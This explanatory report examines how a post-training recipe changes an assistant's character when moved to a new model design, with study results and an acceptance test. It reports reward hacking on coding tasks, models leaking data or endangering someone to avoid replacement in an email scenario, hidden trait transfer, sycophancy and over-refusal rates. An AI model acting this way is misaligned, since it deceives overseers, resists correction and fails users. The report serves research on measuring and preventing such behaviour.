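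One-word rankings don't need a judge, but they can make nearly identical models look different. If one model answers "Freedom" 51 percent of the time and "Love" 49 percent, and another does the reverse, their top words differ even though the frequency of each answer differs by only 2 percentage points. Comparing the probabilities avoids this problem.

Tests of how models behave in tasks most resemble actual use, and they can reveal problems that character tests miss. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both models then cheated in new kinds of tasks but showed almost no bad behavior on character tests.

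Models that score alike on a good behavioral test can still differ in manner. Google DeepMind's team trained versions of Gemini with and without examples that opened by validating the user's feelings. The versions scored about equally on the delusion test, but one opened with validation in 26 percent of responses and the other in 20 percent.

Equal average rates can also hide disagreements about whole kinds of request. Suppose two models each receive 100 borderline requests, 20 of each kind, and refuse these numbers:

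| Kind of request | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | 16 | 4 |
| Lock-picking | 4 | 16 |
| Violent fiction | 12 | 4 |
| Jokes about politicians | 4 | 12 |
| Computer security | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Both models refuse 40 percent of requests, but they treat at least 40 of the 100 differently. If each had refused 40 requests at random, they would have differed on about 48, so the equal totals are almost no evidence that the models agree. They could differ even on computer security, where each refuses four requests, because these may not be the same four. Comparing the models request by request would reveal this, as long as each model answers every request more than once to show how often its own decision changes.

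## Re-running a recipe on a new model design

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on earlier tokens. State-space models such as Mamba and other recurrent networks instead keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with each token. Hybrid models have both attention layers and recurrent layers. Diffusion language models fill in or revise many positions at once rather than generating text from left to right.

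A developer who switches designs usually changes the pretraining data too, so a change in character could come from the design or the data. No published study seems to have separated these two effects for refusals or values. No one seems to have run a matched comparison for diffusion models at all, and it would be hard to do because SFT and DPO both use the probability of a whole response. A diffusion model can usually only estimate that probability, so the developer would have to change the training objective as well as the model.

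### Hybrids and mixtures of experts

The best-matched pair of models comes from the Allen Institute. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a 7B model to compare with Olmo 3 7B, replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones and keeping pretraining nearly the same. They then post-trained it with part of the Olmo 3 recipe. An early SFT stage on written-out reasoning included some new data, but the chat SFT and DPO data were identical to Olmo 3's.

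| Test | Olmo 3 after SFT | Hybrid after SFT | Olmo 3 after DPO | Hybrid after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat replies) | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 |

The two models were fairly close after SFT. Training on the same preference pairs then widened the gap on AlpacaEval from 4 points to 13 in the hybrid's favor, and the gap on BBH from 4 points to 12 in Olmo 3's favor. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the six copies of a 1B model also matched after SFT and separated during DPO, so the divergence may have little to do with architecture.

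Some of the difference could come from software. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the team turned off two optimizations in the program that runs the model. The team suspects that small rounding errors build up as the recurrent layers update their summary. A developer could easily mistake the effect of such errors for a change in character.

Merrill and colleagues say they didn't consider what the new design means for safety. Ettinger and colleagues had already run a large set of safety tests on Olmo 3, including four held back during development. Running the same tests on Olmo Hybrid would come closer than any published result to isolating the effect of architecture on refusals.

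A second comparison does measure refusals, but it varies a different part of the design. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse requests about suicide, violence, weapons, drugs and sexual crimes supportively, with a coping suggestion and a helpline. They applied the same SFT pipeline to two of Alibaba's assistants, using about 7,000 examples. Qwen3.5-27B is dense, so it uses its whole network for every token, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

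| Behavior | Dense model, before → after | Mixture of experts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 17.1% → 0.0% | 17.9% → 0.0% |
| Refused harmless requests that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 13.2% → 3.6% | 13.6% → 5.6% |
| Refused unsafe requests with similar wording (XSTest) | 59.0% → 17.0% | 59.5% → 19.0% |
| Refused the same unsafe requests, given a long safety prompt | 78.5% → 26.5% | 67.0% → 41.0% |

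In the first three rows, the two models stayed within about 2 points of each other. As a side effect, both also became much less likely to refuse unsafe requests on XSTest. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the models learned a template for five topics from the training and treated other unsafe requests as outside it.

The two models matched under one prompt but not under the one in the last row, a long description of how to refuse. With that prompt, the dense model refused 11.5 points more often than the other before training and 14.5 points less often afterward. The later gap is about three standard errors on 200 requests, though each model had only one training run. Both models were finished assistants from the same company, and both already mix attention with recurrent layers, so the comparison can't show what happens when a developer moves from a pure transformer to a hybrid.

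Changing the safety training can have similar effects on quite different models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared training a model to refuse with training it to give the most useful answer that is still safe. It first compared two OpenAI models that were otherwise alike, then the products o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and ability. The two comparisons showed generally similar patterns. This suggests that a recipe shifts different models in the same direction, but it is weak evidence about whether they end up with the same character.

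### How an unchanged recipe becomes a different one

Even if a developer reruns exactly the same code, several parts of a recipe depend on the model it is applied to.

Self-generated data is the clearest case, because the developer can't keep both the procedure and the data the same. In open character training, each student wrote its own reflections and conversations, so a new model would train on new text. The developer could reuse the old model's text, but then the new model would be learning from what another model wrote about itself.

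Rejected responses have a similar problem. Suppose the old model's faults were flattery and long answers, and DPO trained it to prefer a teacher's plain answers over its own. If the new model's answers are plain but curt, the same procedure will train it against curtness. Reusing the old model's rejected answers doesn't solve the problem. If 40 percent of the old model's answers and 1 percent of the new model's were flattering, halving the odds of flattery would reduce those rates to 25 percent and 0.5 percent, and would do nothing about the new model's curtness.

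If the recipe uses a reward model, developers have to decide whether to rebuild it on the new base. A rebuilt reward model may inherit the new base's preferences, as Christian and colleagues found. Keeping the old one avoids this, but its scores will then cover answers unlike those it was trained on, and it may reward a new habit because its training data included too few examples of that habit for it to learn a penalty.

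The KL penalty also changes, because it measures distance from a different starting model, and base models can behave very differently before any instruction training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to three such models and found that Qwen refused 97.5 percent, Llama 47.5 percent and Ministral 29.5 percent. The paper suggests that some companies now include safety examples in pretraining. Suppose a developer applied penalized training directly to these models, with a reward that favors refusal by 2τ. By the formula given earlier, this would multiply each model's odds of refusal by about 7.4. Qwen would then refuse 99.7 percent of the requests and Ministral 76 percent, despite the same reward and penalty strength.

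A new model design may need a different learning rate. OLMo 2, for example, needed much higher rates than Llama. In a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of 128 experts, an average expert learns from only a sixteenth of the tokens in each batch, so its updates are noisier than those of a dense layer. Instead of keeping the rate fixed, a developer could choose rates that move both models equally far from their starting points, as measured by KL divergence on the same prompts.

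Chat formatting can also matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used the same configuration for Llama, Qwen and OLMo 3, except that it changed OLMo 3's standard chat format. That format handled written reasoning in a way that would have made training and testing inconsistent, so keeping the recipe identical would have made the comparison worse.

### Rerun, retune or copy

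Rerunning the recipe unchanged is the most informative of a developer's three main choices for a new design, because no adjustments to the training hide differences between the models. But it is unlikely to produce the best assistant. Merrill and colleagues, for example, expect that Olmo Hybrid would reason better with data adapted to it.

Retuning until the new model meets a list of behavioral targets is closer to what companies do. Its main weakness is that a model can meet a target in the wrong way. If Barmina and colleagues had looked only at SORRY-Bench, their models would have seemed perfect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, but accidentally produced a model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". That model would have met a target that counted only clarifying questions.

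Repeated tuning also favors runs that scored well by luck. If ten candidate runs are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will score about 4.6 points above average by chance. A developer who judges the recipe by that run will overestimate how well it works. Training again with the same settings and new seeds gives an unbiased estimate.

The remaining choice is to have the old model answer a large set of prompts and fine-tune the new model on its responses. This has a good chance of preserving traits that the responses show. When Google DeepMind swapped teachers, for instance, the student's date confusion depended on which teacher it had. But this method copies the old model's faults too, and it does little for situations that the prompts don't cover. A new model with a very different design may also learn poorly from the old one. *Attention to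 Mamba* (2026) notes that attempts to train Mamba models directly on a transformer's outputs have often lost much of the teacher's ability. Its own method first replaces attention with a simpler version and uses the resulting weights to initialize the Mamba layers, while keeping the rest of the transformer.

### Traits hidden in the old model's data

Copying responses might also transfer traits that nobody can see in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction. The student then says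 "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. A short calculation shows why shared weights help. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on some set of prompts change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one small step toward those outputs, using squared error and a step size η, its weights change by

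η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · η JᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move partly in the teacher's direction, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. If the student has a different design, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, and nothing guarantees any overlap.

The calculation covers a teacher changed by training, but the cat-loving teacher only received an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for that case. An instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Some parts of this direction affect unrelated outputs, such as numbers, in ways specific to one model, so a student learns the shift less reliably from a different model's data.

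Later experiments show that transfer doesn't strictly require matching weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small Pythia models with different starting weights, different orders of pretraining data and different sizes. It also found transfer in both directions between a Pythia model and OLMo-1B. These two models have different architectures, but both are transformers and they divide text into tokens in similar ways.

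The effect can be far weaker when the teacher and student come from different model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the run. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

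Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is dependable even within a model family. In their experiments it was strongest when they trained low-rank adapters of a certain size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student trained to inherit a liking for wolves named them in 50 percent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 13 percent without it. Before training, it named them in 9 percent.

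Weaker transfer between different base models is partly reassuring for a developer moving to a new design, because a hidden fault in the old model is less likely to pass through unrelated data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which hidden influence through natural language did cross model families, so ordinary responses are riskier than numbers. Weaker transfer could also remove traits the developer wants to keep. If each generation of an assistant learned partly from data written by its predecessor, and both came from the same base model, some of the character may have passed between them without any training example showing it. A new design could lose that part even if the developer reused every example.

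### Describing the character before chat training

Another approach is alignment midtraining, the stage of training on documents that Anthropic has used with Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, similar to a constitution, and then fine-tuned them on conversations that follow the spec. The documents are fixed text, so a developer can reuse them on a new model design with few changes.

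The simplest experiment used two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. One copy trained on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses as a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained the same taste as a preference for American things. Both then had the same SFT on conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The results, averaged over four seeds, clearly show one SFT dataset producing different values because the models had learned different things beforehand.

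A more practical test put models in charge of a company's email, where they discovered they might be replaced and could leak data or endanger someone to prevent it. The spec explained why a model shouldn't put its own survival first. The table shows how often models took harmful actions. The comparison method trained models on conversations that included written reasoning, without first training them on documents.

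| Starting model | No added training | SFT with written reasoning | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

SFT alone widened the gap between the two models from 14 points to 34, while adding the documents reduced it to 2. If this held more widely, documents would be a good way to carry a character to a new base model. However, the gap can't be large when both models' rates are low, and with much more data, SFT with written reasoning also brought Qwen3 close to zero. In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors said that these runs started from instruction-tuned models, not base models. The experiment therefore shows that documents can correct two finished assistants from one company, but it doesn't show that the same training would produce the same assistant from two base models.

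The Gemini 3 Flash experiments that carried traits over from chat to agent tasks also included training on documents. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training first on invented forum threads, emails and research papers in which Gemini shows the desired traits, then on the synthetic conversations. The documents improved scores on most, but not all, of the safety tests, often adding to the gains from the conversations.

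The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents. Early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities, and the team thinks it helped to start from the pretrained model instead of one with chat training. They also suspect that a short list of traits makes a poor basis for documents. If every document shows a situation that calls for a trait and a model that displays it, the model being trained may learn to display the trait all the time. Their most successful version explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team did all this work on one model, so a developer with a new design might have to repeat the weeks of adjustment.

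Baines and colleagues give a better idea of how much the benefit varies between models, because they used the same procedure on several. In their shipping experiment, the documents described seven rules, but the later fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, a large mixture-of-experts model, but only from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. No amount of documents they tried changed Gemma 3 4B's behavior. The models differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the effect of architecture.

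Small amounts of text can even have opposite effects on different models. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) fine-tuned two models on sets of 100 passages about animal welfare. Most versions of Llama 3.2 1B became less favorable to animal welfare, while most versions of Mistral 7B, which started out less favorable than Llama, stayed the same or became slightly more favorable. The gains from training on documents can also be short-lived. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

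### An acceptance test for the new model

Whichever method the developer chooses, they need a way to decide whether the new assistant is close enough to the old one. They should choose the traits and tests before seeing any results, and the tests should include some situations unlike the training data. They should also fix the settings, then train both models with several new seeds, which vary the recipe's randomness but not the pretraining.

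The variation between the old model's seeds can then set the tolerance. One reasonable choice is two standard deviations, since rerunning the old recipe on the old model could easily have changed a score by that much. With ten runs of each model and similar variation in both, a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between their averages is

difference ± 1.73 × SD × √(2/10) = difference ± 0.78 × SD

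The new model passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the boundary, the developer needs more runs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Measure | Old | New | SD between seeds | Tolerance | Interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses borderline requests in chat | 60% | 62% | 3 | ±6 | −0.3 to 4.3 | Pass |
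| Chooses honesty over kindness | 70% | 71% | 2.5 | ±5 | −0.9 to 2.9 | Pass |
| Gives up a correct answer when a user objects | 20% | 23% | 2 | ±4 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Unclear |
| Breaks a rule to finish a task with tools | 8% | 22% | 3 | ±6 | 11.7 to 16.3 | Fail |

Requiring the whole interval to be within the tolerance matters because an ordinary significance test is less likely to detect a difference when the experiment is small. With only two noisy runs of each model, the developer would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the models match.

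Five runs per model aren't enough. With five, identical models would pass any one measure about 77 percent of the time, and all four only about a third of the time, assuming the measures are independent. With ten, they would pass all four about 95 percent of the time. The developer could save money by running ten seeds through SFT and fewer through the later stages, but that would leave more uncertainty about DPO and reinforcement learning, where similar models have diverged before.

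A tolerance based on variation between seeds makes the test easy to pass if the old model is erratic. For serious behaviors such as blackmail or breaking rules, the developer should also set a fixed limit that no run may exceed.

The developer should also compare refusals request by request. If two runs of the old model differ on 12 of 100 borderline requests, while an old and a new run differ on 25, switching models has changed which requests are refused. Repeating the tests with a few different system prompts would also help, since the two Qwen models matched under one prompt but not another.

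When an existing detector that reads a model's internal activations finds nothing in a new design, it may just be reading the wrong part of the model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used a detector of this kind to find sycophancy in several models, but it found no signal in Falcon-H1R, a hybrid of transformer and Mamba layers. The paper attributes this to the detector reading only the transformer part. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a detector for harmful requests can carry over from a transformer to a state-space model, but only after researchers align the two models' activations.

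In the example, the new model matches the old one in chat but fails when it uses tools. This suggests that the recipe included demonstrations of the chat behavior, while the tool behavior depended on the base model. The developer could add examples of following rules while using tools, or documents explaining why the rules matter, then test on new tasks. Retuning the learning rate until this one score improves would be a mistake, because the same gap might remain in untested tasks.

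If the new model fails at behavior that the training data demonstrate thousands of times, the developer should first check the chat format, the software and the learning rate, because SFT should have taught that behavior. If the models match after SFT but differ after preference training, the likely causes are the rejected responses, the reward model and the KL penalty. Training the new model once with the old reward model and once with a rebuilt one would show how much the reward model contributes to the difference.

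None of these checks can show whether the architecture or the pretraining text caused a failure. To find out, the developer would have to train small versions of both designs on both sets of pretraining text, then apply the same recipe to all four models. This is the same crossed design, with architecture and text in place of base model and dataset. It is expensive, but small models might be enough to identify the cause.
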